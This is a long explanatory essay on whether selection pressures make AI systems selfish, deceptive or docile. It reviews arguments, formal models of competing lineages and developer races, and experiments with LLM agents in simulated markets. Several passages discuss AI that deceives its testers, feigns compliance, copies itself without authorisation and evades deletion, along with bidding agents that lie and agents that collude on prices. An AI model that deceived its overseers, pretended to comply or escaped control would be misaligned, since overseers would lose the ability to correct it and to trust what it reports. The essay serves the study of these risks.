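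Boudry and Friederich think the outcome depends mostly on whether anyone with foresight controls the process. They compare AI with domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Many dog breeds became gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or did not breed from them. These dogs became less selfish even though they met Lewontin's conditions. Similarly, GPT-5 came from people deciding which model to develop and release, rather than from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

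This exposes a gap in Hendrycks's argument. He bases his claim that selection produces selfishness on wild animals, but he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because selection can occur either way. That difference matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not push breeders to neglect safety, since airlines have competed for decades while flying became much safer. Passengers want safe flights, regulators insist on them, and an airline that fails to provide them can go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

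Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has many more uses and engineers understand less of how it works. The airline comparison has another weakness. Everyone hears about a crash, and the airline loses business. Customers would have less reason to leave an AI supplier whose product did its damage slowly, secretly or to somebody else.

### Who controls the copying?

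Boudry and Friederich concede that selection could produce the selfish, domineering agents that Hendrycks fears. This could happen if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision as computer viruses do, and if the copies vary and compete for computing power and money.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026. In their "breeder" scenario, people control reproduction and decide what counts as success. In their "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the standard. Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists, and Steels, an AI researcher, warn that AI capable of evolving may soon emerge.

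An early ecosystem was Tierra, a simulated world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites, deception and arms races evolved there, though inside a closed system. Müller and colleagues regard a more recent case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Over time, the agents also get better at improving themselves. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this makes it a breeder system, although a program carries out the breeding day to day.

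Publicly available models are harder to classify, because anyone can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues think this is more like ecology than farming. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its model may then select for holding users' attention or evading filters. Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers produced medieval crop varieties without a central plan, and people bred dogs in many different directions. Breeders' varied tastes should make it less likely that every AI ends up selfish.

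That reply works if the breeders want different things. Hobbyists may, but companies in the same market all want to beat their competitors, and armies all want to win. They could still favour the same traits without ever consulting one another.

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect attempts to stop AI from copying itself could make it harder to stop, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million unauthorised copies are running, and 1,000 of them are slightly better at hiding. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the evasive ones. If the survivors multiply back to a million after each sweep, about half of all copies will be evasive after three sweeps. The fourth sweep will leave about 55,000 copies, compared with about 10,000 after the first.

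Boudry published a shorter version of his objections in PNAS and called the assessment of how close the danger is "overstated". In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and had exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They accept that evolution did not cause this, but say it makes an ecosystem possible.

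Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry thinks some will probably get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But computer viruses are only a rough guide, because most of them, by his and Friederich's own account, copy themselves without any source of variation. Software that could rewrite itself and pass on the changes might adapt much faster.

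How near that is depends on facts nobody systematically measures. Even after an escape, the copies must still survive, vary and pass on their differences. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

### Can breeders see what they are breeding?

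Control over copying is of limited use if breeders cannot tell which systems are safe. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, Müller and colleagues think even the breeder scenario could fail because developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might also help it deceive people and escape control. Farmers, by contrast, bred animals for traits that did not affect people's ability to control the animals' reproduction. Disobedience in AI could therefore spread along with cognitive ability, although no developer wanted it.

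Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that a program can get better at a task without acquiring a desire to dominate. But a chess program learns nothing about the people who supervise it. An agent that can write software, use the internet and recognise when it is being tested has abilities that directly affect how easily people can control it.

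The PNAS reply adds that breeders can judge complex AI only by its "phenotype", meaning its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail badly about ten times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry points out that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes and judged only what they could see. He accepts that selecting this way has risks. The comparison still seems too comforting, because a breeder may notice a dog's hidden fault before breeding from it, while a developer can deploy a million copies of a faulty model on the day of its release.

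Deception makes testing harder still, because an AI could hide selfish aims from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI must already have selfish aims, so the argument assumes the selfishness it should explain. This is a sound objection to the claim that natural selection is the source of selfishness. But flawed training could produce the first deceptive systems, and selection could then preserve those that testers failed to catch.

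Suppose deceptive systems look so impressive that developers copy them twice as often as honest ones, unless a test exposes them. If tests catch a share *d* of them in each generation, their odds against honest systems change by a factor of

2 × (1 − *d*)

If tests catch 60% of deceptive systems, the factor is 0.8 and deception dies out. If they catch 40%, the factor is 1.2, and deceptive systems would grow from 5% of the population to half in about 16 generations. Breeding removes deception as long as tests catch more than half of the deceptive systems. However, the survivors may be better at deceiving the tests, so the share caught could fall unless the tests improve too.

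Boudry doubts that current models deceive in any full sense. He thinks they mostly continue a story, so a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would. He also says developers respond to such behaviour by retraining their models, which should make it rarer. A model's motives affect which behaviours will spread, even if they may not matter to a buyer harmed by false information. If deception appears only in certain scenarios and brings no advantage, selection should not make it more common.

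Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, expects competition to make AI submissive. Animals have to keep themselves alive, and natural selection gave them drives that help. An animal that spits out bitter berries, for example, is less likely to poison itself. AI systems don't have to keep themselves alive, because data centre staff keep them running. People keep the systems that satisfy them, so Heylighen expects AI to flatter its users and agree with them, and he sees no reason for it to want power.

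Heylighen thinks flattery brings its own dangers. Chatbots have encouraged some people's delusions, and he cites cases of psychosis and suicide. Hendrycks had predicted flattery. People who train an AI to be truthful can reward only what they believe to be true, so it may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Hendrycks treats flattery as a harmful trait that helps AI to spread, while Heylighen treats it as the opposite of selfishness. Both think it arises because users cannot always tell good advice from pleasing advice.

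Heylighen may be too confident that tame AI will lack ambition. He says language models absorb human values from their training texts, which contain plenty of greed and rivalry as well as kindness. He calls these acquired values "preferences", in contrast to the deeper drives of living things. But a preference can still affect what an agent does with a bank account or a weapon.

### Lapdogs and guard dogs

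If the breeding argument is right, AI will have the traits its buyers want, and not every buyer wants gentle AI. People bred lapdogs, but also guard dogs and fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". If an army selected the AI systems most lethal to its enemies, those systems would still be domesticated, because people would control their reproduction. Cowen acknowledged that how ruthless people want AI to be depends on the job, and wondered about AI in finance.

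Such buyers want AI that is docile towards them and aggressive towards their rivals, much like the parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's model, who made sacrifices for their own group and fought outsiders. This combination may be difficult to breed reliably. Some fighting dogs attack their owners, and an agent that has learned to deceive an enemy's officers may be able to deceive its own. If aggression towards rivals is hard to separate from aggression towards owners, selecting for it would also weaken the owner's control, as Müller and colleagues fear.

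In a 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, Ramsey and Tao deny that selfishness is the source of the danger from AI. A guard dog, for example, may unselfishly risk its life for its owner but still be dangerous to a stranger. If AI can also be dangerous without being selfish, each army could have exactly the AI it ordered and everyone could still be in more danger.

Boudry says the harm in such cases comes from human intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs an addictive cigarette. That is true of each army's decision to buy an aggressive system, but no general chose the overall level of aggression that results when every army buys one. If the armies with the most aggressive systems win or attract imitators, selection could raise that level further.

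The pressures that made flying safer would do little to stop this. Airline passengers risk their own lives and can choose another airline, but the people most at risk from an army's weapons are not its customers.

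## Under what conditions do harmful AI lineages win in formal models?

Researchers have built several formal models of the kind Cowen asked for. Most describe competition between lineages, each a line of copies or successors descended from one AI system, and are designed to show which behavior makes a lineage grow fastest.

### How one bad round can end a lineage

The model in *Alignment by Socialization*, by Brennan, Lo and Zhao, starts with copies of one agent that repeatedly choose between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. Each round rewards the same choice for every copy, finishing the task in 80% of rounds and following the rule in the other 20%. Copies that make the rewarded choice each leave *m* copies, and the rest leave none. A lineage that always pursues the task therefore dies out in the first round that rewards following the rule, which is on average the fifth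 round.

If a share *f* of the copies pursue the task, the lineage multiplies by *m* × *f* in a task round and by *m* × (1 − *f*) in a conduct round. Over many rounds its average growth, in logarithms, is

ln *m* + 0.8 ln *f* + 0.2 ln(1 − *f*)

The slope of this expression, 0.8/*f* − 0.2/(1 − *f*), is zero at *f* = 0.8. The lineage that grows fastest therefore splits its copies 80 to 20, although each copy then succeeds only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If each successful copy leaves two others, the results are:

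| Share of copies pursuing the task | How often a copy succeeds | Lineage's long-run growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | +21% |
| 90% | 74% | +16% |
| 99% | 79% | −21% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinct at the first conduct round |

Splitting helps only because all the copies face the same round. If each copy faced a separate round, the lineage would do best by sending every copy to the task. If there were a 50% chance that all copies faced the same round, it would do best by sending 88% of them.

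Four fifths of the winning lineage's copies break the rule even in conduct rounds, so it is not especially well behaved. It matches whatever the environment rewards. In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, the lineage that always pursues the task grows fastest, so its success there is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Giving an agent fixed weights for the task and the rule does not solve this problem. In one of the paper's examples, people never reward breaking a rule whose importance is 2 or more. Even with the best fixed weights, the agent breaks a rule of importance 2.5 more than half the time once the task's value exceeds 3.4.

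The lineage here corresponds to an institution, and its copies to the units inside it. An army whose units all follow one doctrine runs the same risk as a lineage whose copies all act alike. The army could protect itself by splitting only if its units could follow different doctrines and the successful ones could rebuild the rest. Armies also seldom perish after one wrong choice, and the best split changes when failure is partial.

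Shared fate would also matter in the simulation by Johnson and colleagues, where overconfident states fought separate wars. If those states all relied on the same faulty software, one failure might eliminate all of them, including those that had won by luck.

### Helpfulness as insurance

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use similar mathematics to ask when selection favours AI that helps people. A helpful copy gives up a fraction *c* of the resources it could have used to reproduce, while a self-directed copy gives up nothing. If helpfulness simply makes humanity richer, and richer people run more AI of every kind, self-directed lineages benefit as much as helpful ones without giving up any resources.

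Helpfulness can still pay if systems sometimes fail together. In each cycle of training and deployment, there is a chance *p* that a fault in shared software or hardware disables every copy in a lineage. People then restore each helpful copy with probability *s* and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*. A restored copy leaves *H* successors. Every copy also leaves *A* successors through the lineage's own ability to recover. The average number of successors is therefore:

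| | After a shared failure | In a normal cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful copy | *sH* + *A* | *m*(1 − *c*) |
| Self-directed copy | (1 − *s*)*H* + *A* | *m* |

In the simplest case, people judge perfectly (*s* = 1) and AI cannot restore itself (*A* = 0). If a share *f* of a lineage's copies are helpful, its average log growth is *p* ln(*fH*) + (1 − *p*) ln[*m*(1 − *cf*)], which is highest at *f* = *p*/*c*. If failures strike in 2% of cycles (*p* = 0.02) and helpful copies multiply 10% less in the other cycles (*c* = 0.1), the best share is 20%. Helpful copies insure the lineage against failures, so the best share is lower when failures are rarer or when helping reduces growth more.

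With imperfect judgement and some self-restoration, the best share becomes

*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The second term is the protection that self-directed copies get anyway, either because people restore them by mistake or because the lineage restores itself.

People therefore need to be quite accurate. When AI cannot restore itself, selection favours some helpfulness only if

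*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c* + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

With the same 2% and 10%, this is 0.118/0.138, or about 86%. If people were right 80% of the time, which is well above chance, the lineage that never helped anyone would still grow fastest. Even at 90% accuracy, the best share is only about 8%.

Rewards in normal times can change this result. Suppose people reward a system they judge helpful with an extra fraction *B* of its normal output. The lineage that always helps then grows fastest if (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*. At 90% accuracy, a reward of 12.5% would offset a 10% cost.

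### When AI can recover without people

Even with perfect judgement, helpfulness disappears once *A*/*H* reaches *p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*]. In the same example, this threshold is about 0.2, so helping people gives AI no reproductive advantage once it can restore itself a fifth as well as they can restore it.

A lineage can reach that level by investing in its own backups. Lo and Zhao find that selection then favors lineages that invest nothing in backups as long as helping people gives more protection per unit of resources. Selection switches abruptly to lineages that don't help people at all once backups give more protection.

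Growth in the number of AI systems can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed total amount, each system's share shrinks as the population grows. A lineage that starts with an *A*/*H* of 0.05 reaches the threshold once the AI population has roughly quadrupled.

People may also die out even if some AI remains helpful. In the model, helpful AI activity raises human population growth, self-directed activity lowers it, and both effects grow with the amount of AI. If a self-directed copy does half as much harm as a helpful copy does good, at least a third of the copies must be helpful for people to survive once AI's influence becomes very large. The 20% in the example would fall short, and if AI could also outgrow humanity without human help, the human population would eventually decline to zero.

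AI that depended completely on people could not eliminate them in this way. As the number of people fell, they could restore less of the AI population after each failure, so that population would also shrink and do less harm.

Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 random combinations of assumptions in which AI could not restore itself and people gave no normal-time rewards. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in only 2.4% of them. When they made four of the assumptions more favourable at once, the figure rose to 99.7%. These percentages mainly show how much the conclusion depends on the chosen numbers. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured how often such failures occur or how accurately people would respond.

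The outcome also depends on luck. In 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different random failures, helpfulness rose high enough to secure human growth within ten human generations in 52% of runs.

### Who pays for the judging?

People must also be willing to find out which systems are helpful, which takes effort. The benefits may go to everyone, including people who never check. Lo and Zhao model this with careful people, who judge AI before restoring it, and careless people, who restore it at random. The careful grow faster than the careless only if

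private share of the benefit × AI's influence × helpful share of AI × benefit of helpful AI > cost of checking

If careless people gain as much from helpful AI as careful people do, the private share is zero and carefulness dies out. Human judgement then becomes less accurate, and helpful AI later disappears.

A private benefit from checking may not be enough if too few people are careful at the start. If careful people are right 95% of the time, about 79% of people must be careful to reach the example's average accuracy of 86%. Below that share, selection favours unhelpful AI, so careful people gain nothing from checking. Above it, more checking makes AI more helpful, which makes checking more worthwhile.

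The model treats carefulness as an inherited trait, so carefulness would decline very slowly. In practice, people could choose to stop checking within months because they knew others would check, but the public-good problem would be the same. Companies that buy AI face this problem too, since each would prefer a rival to pay for thorough tests of a shared supplier.

### Penalties that reward pretence

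People can also punish bad systems by limiting their deployment or computing power. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under a penalty that removes a fraction of a system's offspring. The first type is self-directed and risks punishment. The second complies honestly, which puts it at a 10% disadvantage. The third is self-directed but pretends to comply, at a 15% disadvantage, and the fourth copies itself outside human control, at a 20% disadvantage. Tests misjudge 10% of the first two types, while the other two avoid punishment altogether.

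The table gives each type's growth as a percentage of what a self-directed system would achieve without penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Honest | Pretending | Escaping | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 73 | 87 | 85 | 80 | Honest |
| 90% | 19 | 82 | 85 | 80 | Pretending |

In this example, honest systems win only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If it is smaller, the self-directed type wins because the penalty harms it less than obeying would. A larger penalty does too much damage to honest systems that fail the test by mistake.

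The range of penalties that favour honesty depends on the tests' error rate. At a 2% error rate, any penalty above about 10% favours honesty. At a 30% error rate, no penalty does, because any penalty large enough to make honesty beat open self-direction also makes pretence beat honesty.

The effects of control may not last either. Suppose helping people reduces a system's reproduction by 5% per cycle, and people stop penalising self-directed systems and treat all AI alike. After 50 cycles, the ratio of fully helpful to self-directed systems falls to about 8% of its starting level (0.95^50 ≈ 0.08). The change is slower when people still somewhat prefer helpful systems. In simulations of three such cases, the median time for the population to come close to its long-run mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles. At two cycles a year, 600 cycles would take 300 years, and developers would deliberately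 redesign their systems many times before then.

The result about penalties applies easily to companies. A firm can ignore a regulation, obey it, appear to obey it or move its business abroad, and the most profitable response will spread if profitable firms grow or others copy them. The result applies to armies only if someone can restrict an army's growth, as inspectors under an enforceable treaty might.

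### Institutions that act as one

The insurance argument is harder to apply to armies and companies. The copies in a lineage can act independently, so some can help people while others put all their resources into growth. But an institution under one command may have to choose a single policy for everyone in it.

Lo and Zhao also analyse the extreme case in which all copies in a lineage take the same action. Selection then favours either complete helpfulness or none. With failures in 2% of cycles, a cost of 10% and no normal-time rewards, helpfulness wins only if people judge with at least 99.4% accuracy, compared with 86% in the earlier case. Even if people judge perfectly, helpfulness loses once the lineage can restore itself 0.6% as well as people can restore it, compared with 20% in the earlier case.

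For companies, the equivalent of restoration could be a government rescue in a financial crisis. The prospect of rescue would favour prudent banks only if the government could tell them from reckless ones and let the reckless ones fail. A bank with enough reserves to survive alone would have less reason to care what the government thought. For a state, restoration might be help from allies after a defeat. In both cases, some dependence on others can support good conduct, but the calculation suggests that rare rescues are a weak incentive for an institution that acts as a single agent.

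### AI that designs its successors

Lo and Zhao's lineages pass on fixed habits. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers systems that write their own successors, which may look nothing like their parents. An AI system determines which successors it proposes, while people control "fitness", the amount of computing power that they give to each system's descendants. The amount of a new design in the next generation is the sum, over all its possible parents, of

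amount of the parent × parent's fitness × chance that the parent proposes the design

Harris shows that a lineage's size is the product of its average fitness in every generation so far, so the lineage with the highest immediate fitness does not necessarily win. If a system has a fitness of 3 but its successors all have a fitness of 1.1, its lineage grows about 7-fold in ten generations. A rival lineage with a fitness of 1.5 in every generation grows about 58-fold. Harris calls the long-run growth factor the lineage exponent. If one heritable trait's exponent stays above that of all the alternatives, the trait's share of the population tends towards 100%.

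Selection need not improve fitness. If every system designs a worse successor, people can choose only among worsening designs. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level under two further conditions: fitness has an upper limit, and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and makes only more copies of itself. Locked copies preserve good designs when later experiments fail. Without an upper limit on fitness, useless systems can remain a large part of the population.

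Even maximum fitness may not be good for people. If a system's expected usefulness is bounded and varies continuously with its fitness, the population's expected usefulness approaches its level at maximum fitness, which could be low. If a single bad system could cause unlimited harm, even a tiny share of such systems could outweigh all the good ones.

Harris applies this to deception by adding two scores:

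fitness = contribution from real ability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

If successors inherit ability and deception independently, and the conditions for convergence hold, both traits rise to their highest reachable levels. Selection for ability does not eliminate deception, because a system can have both. Suppose the highest reachable ability adds 6 to a system's score and the highest reachable deception adds 3. An honest system can then score at most 6, while an equally able deceptive system can score 9.

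This supports part of Hendrycks's argument, but only if deception helps a system gain resources without reducing its ability. If people could usually detect deception, it might reduce fitness. Harris thinks automatic tests could remove the reward for deceiving human judges, though systems might still cheat the tests.

Companies and armies fit the model poorly. Harris leaves out communication, strategic interaction and designs that combine several parents, whereas armies routinely borrow from allies and enemies. No general can produce a locked copy of an army, so there is less reason to expect steady convergence. Investors could play the part of the people who allocate resources to companies, but nobody fully controls the fitness of armies, because enemies and the outcomes of wars also affect which armies grow.

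The result about deception carries over better to selection inside an organisation. If bosses promote people or AI agents partly for real ability and partly for making a good impression, both ability and skill at impressing bosses can spread, as ability and deception do in Harris's lineages.

### Races between developers

In other models, the developers themselves compete. *To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han and colleagues, 2020) models developers that can take safety precautions or skip them. Developers copy strategies that earn more, so selection works by imitation.

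In a simple version of a short race, an unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but has a chance *r* of losing everything in an accident. If a safe pair shares a prize worth 1 per unit of time, the average payoffs are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − *r*)*s* | (1 − *r*)*s*/2 |

When safe and unsafe developers are equally common, safe developers do better only if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). Developers as a group would gain from universal safety if *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 78% and 33%. When *r* is between these thresholds, unsafe development spreads even though all developers would do better if they all developed safely.

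When the risk is below 33%, developers who all acted cautiously would lose more from slowing down than they would gain from avoiding accidents. Han and colleagues therefore warn against regulating every race in the same way. But this calculation includes only the developers' losses. If accidents also hurt the public, caution would be worthwhile at a lower risk.

These conclusions also apply to armies that copy one another's programmes, if each army can see what its rival did and whether it worked. A secret programme would be harder to copy. An accident could also go unnoticed by other armies, or leave the army that had it unable to serve as an example.

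*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread among more firms, more goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives.

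When there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out gives up the prize but would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe.

For example, suppose winning is worth 10 and a catastrophe costs every firm 100. If only your rival races, the risk of catastrophe is 18%, so staying out is worth −18. If you race too, the risk rises to 20%, and you have an even chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −16. So you race, even though both firms would be better off if neither did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a disaster shared by all competitors may not deter any of them.

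But you would stay out if joining added a lot of danger. If it raised the risk to 28%, for example, joining would be worth 3.6 − 28 = −24.4. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the two firms in a model by Fudenberg and Koh race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to slow down.

Models also differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an earlier model by one of the Chicago study's three researchers, everybody perishes if dangerous activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but further competitors reduce recklessness, probably because each then has a smaller chance of winning the prize and so less to lose by holding back. In the Chicago study, however,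 extra firms shift a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Merging companies could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on which assumption is closer to the truth.

The firms in the Chicago study choose to race because they foresee what their rivals will do, so the race doesn't require any firm to fail, leave successors or copy a winner. The same reasoning could apply to two rival states deciding whether to automate their armies, even though two states are far too few for selection to have much effect.

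## What have experiments with AI agents shown?

Researchers who build formal models assume how much each trait helps an AI lineage grow. They can instead run experiments in which AI agents compete, replace the losers with altered copies of the winners, and see which traits spread. Many experiments on competing agents leave out the replacement step, so selection among agents does not cause any changes in behaviour they find.

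### A market that ruined arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets that did include replacement. Each market had 20 agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round every agent answered the same question, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. All the prompts descended from a two-sentence original that described the agent as an assistant for an arithmetic service.

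Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents were fined 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid no fines but were charged 1 unit for each token (word fragment) they wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation" for a newcomer. Prompts varied, success affected which ones lasted, and newcomers inherited them from successful agents, so both markets met Lewontin's conditions.

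A third version had no money. Each round the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of agents they had also picked at random. This neutral control shows what rewriting does to prompts when success makes no difference. Each version ran ten times for 25 rounds, with these average results:

| Version | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Original agents with descendants at the end |
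|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| No money | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although the market did not charge for accuracy itself. A language model does long multiplication much better if it writes out the steps, and the steps use tokens. At the start, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Prompts that discouraged writing out the steps saved money, so they survived and spread. By the last rounds, they contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

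Accuracy was a correlated trait in this market, because it changed only through its link with token use. The correlation between the two was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and about as strong in the neutral control, so the link came from the model and the task, not the market. The researchers had switched off Claude's separate reasoning mode, so the agents could work through problems only in the text they paid for. With a calculator, an agent could have given short, correct answers, and the same charge might have done no harm. Predicting a market rule's side effects therefore requires knowing how the competitors' traits are connected, as well as what the rule rewards.

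Saving money cannot have been the agents' reason for cutting corners. Their prompts did not mention payments or bankruptcy, and they received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the rules either. Like the traffic in Alchian's example, the prompts changed in a direction that nobody had planned.

The control helps show how much selection contributed. Its accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even without money. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that Claude tends to add instructions to work carefully when it rewrites a prompt. This tendency may account for about half of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, selection worked against this tendency, so the final accuracy of 10% is even worse when compared with the control's 67%. Pilgrim and colleagues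 attribute three of the four market changes to selection. The exception is the rise in token use in the market that fined mistakes, which did not differ significantly from the control.

Luck probably shaped the details of the final agents' prompts. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single original agent, so any other quirk in that agent's prompt had a good chance of spreading too, whether or not it saved money.

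The experiment also suggests that organisations renting the same model can still differ enough for selection to act on. The model was the same throughout, and differences in instructions alone were enough to take accuracy to 94% in one market and 10% in another.

Pilgrim and colleagues accept that their market was artificial. They used one model and one kind of task, adjusted some settings after a pilot, and did not let agents trade or talk. They chose arithmetic because researchers already knew that writing out the steps improves accuracy. The result shows that selection can produce a harmful side effect, but not how often it would produce one that nobody had foreseen. Real customers would also complain about wrong sums. Pilgrim and colleagues agree that bad agents should do worse where somebody checks the work, but point out that in some jobs nobody checks it, or nobody can.

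One suggested follow-up is a market that prices both accuracy and brevity. By the final averages, agents in the accurate population wrote 283 more tokens than those in the terse one and were right 84 percentage points more often. If tokens cost 1 unit each, the accurate agents would earn more once the fine per mistake exceeded about 337 units.

In the debate over selfish and tame AI, these results are evidence that conduct nobody chose can spread among AI agents. Pilgrim and colleagues say the cheap, useless agents resemble what Hendrycks calls selfish. But the agents were not seeking power. They only answered sums, and they could not spend their balances, obstruct rivals or resist removal. The population moved towards cheap answers, and cheapness became a written policy in the surviving prompts, but nothing suggests that any agent had an internal goal of making money.

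### When agents know the rules

Selection can favour cooperation too. Vallinder and Hughes tested this in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), using models their developers have long since replaced. Twelve agents each started with 10 units. In every round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. Everyone would grow rich if all gave generously, but each agent did better by keeping its units and accepting gifts. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations.

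Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three runs out of five. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and GPT-4o became less generous. The starting point seemed to matter, as it did in Choi and Bowles's model of war. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two, although five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

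The same institution could also help one society and hurt another. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend their own resources to destroy a partner's, societies of Claude agents hardly ever used this punishment and ended up richer, while Gemini agents used it in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

This experiment involved selection, but the agents knew that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it. It also had no neutral control, in which agents survived at random. In the runs the researchers examined most closely, new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have changed because new agents rewrote the advice, even if survival had been random. Vallinder and Hughes say they could not rule this out.

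### Revision and training under competition

Agents can also change their behavior without being replaced. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities and costs, while the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders claimed. After a bidding session, the agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, without a population of rivals or any inheritance from the winners.

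When the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, the six models won between 2% and 10% of contracts before the revision and between 20% and 48% after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood was already 84% to 94% before the revision, and it rose to 90% to 98%. Lies also spread through more of the conversation, with the share of turns containing a deceptive claim rising from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. But win rates rose far more than lying did, so better salesmanship may explain much of the success.

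*Evolving Deception* describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative would beat, but a single revision by a single agent cannot show this. Agents could also win after revising their instructions towards honesty. Gemini won every contract after such a revision, although the auditing model still found deception in about 40% of Gemini's turns. Deceptive strategies did transfer better to new kinds of contract. Qwen won all of its new contracts with a strategy revised towards deception, and 67% with one revised towards honesty.

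*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) describes an experiment in which two GPT-5.2 agents sold competing products while another model read their sales records and revised the prompt they shared. After three rounds of editing, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. The strategy also worked in four markets that were not used in the editing. However, total profit did not change significantly, and the agents were already charging more than competitive prices before the editing began.

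Tian's result does not come from selection, because no seller failed and no prompt outlasted a rival. The editor acted more like a consultant advising both sellers at once than like a market. Its task was to raise their combined profit, so collusion was close to what it was told to produce.

Competition can also shape models through training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated audiences. A model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign message or social media post, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each version. In the sales task, at least, the improvement held with human judges, who preferred one trained model's pitches to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

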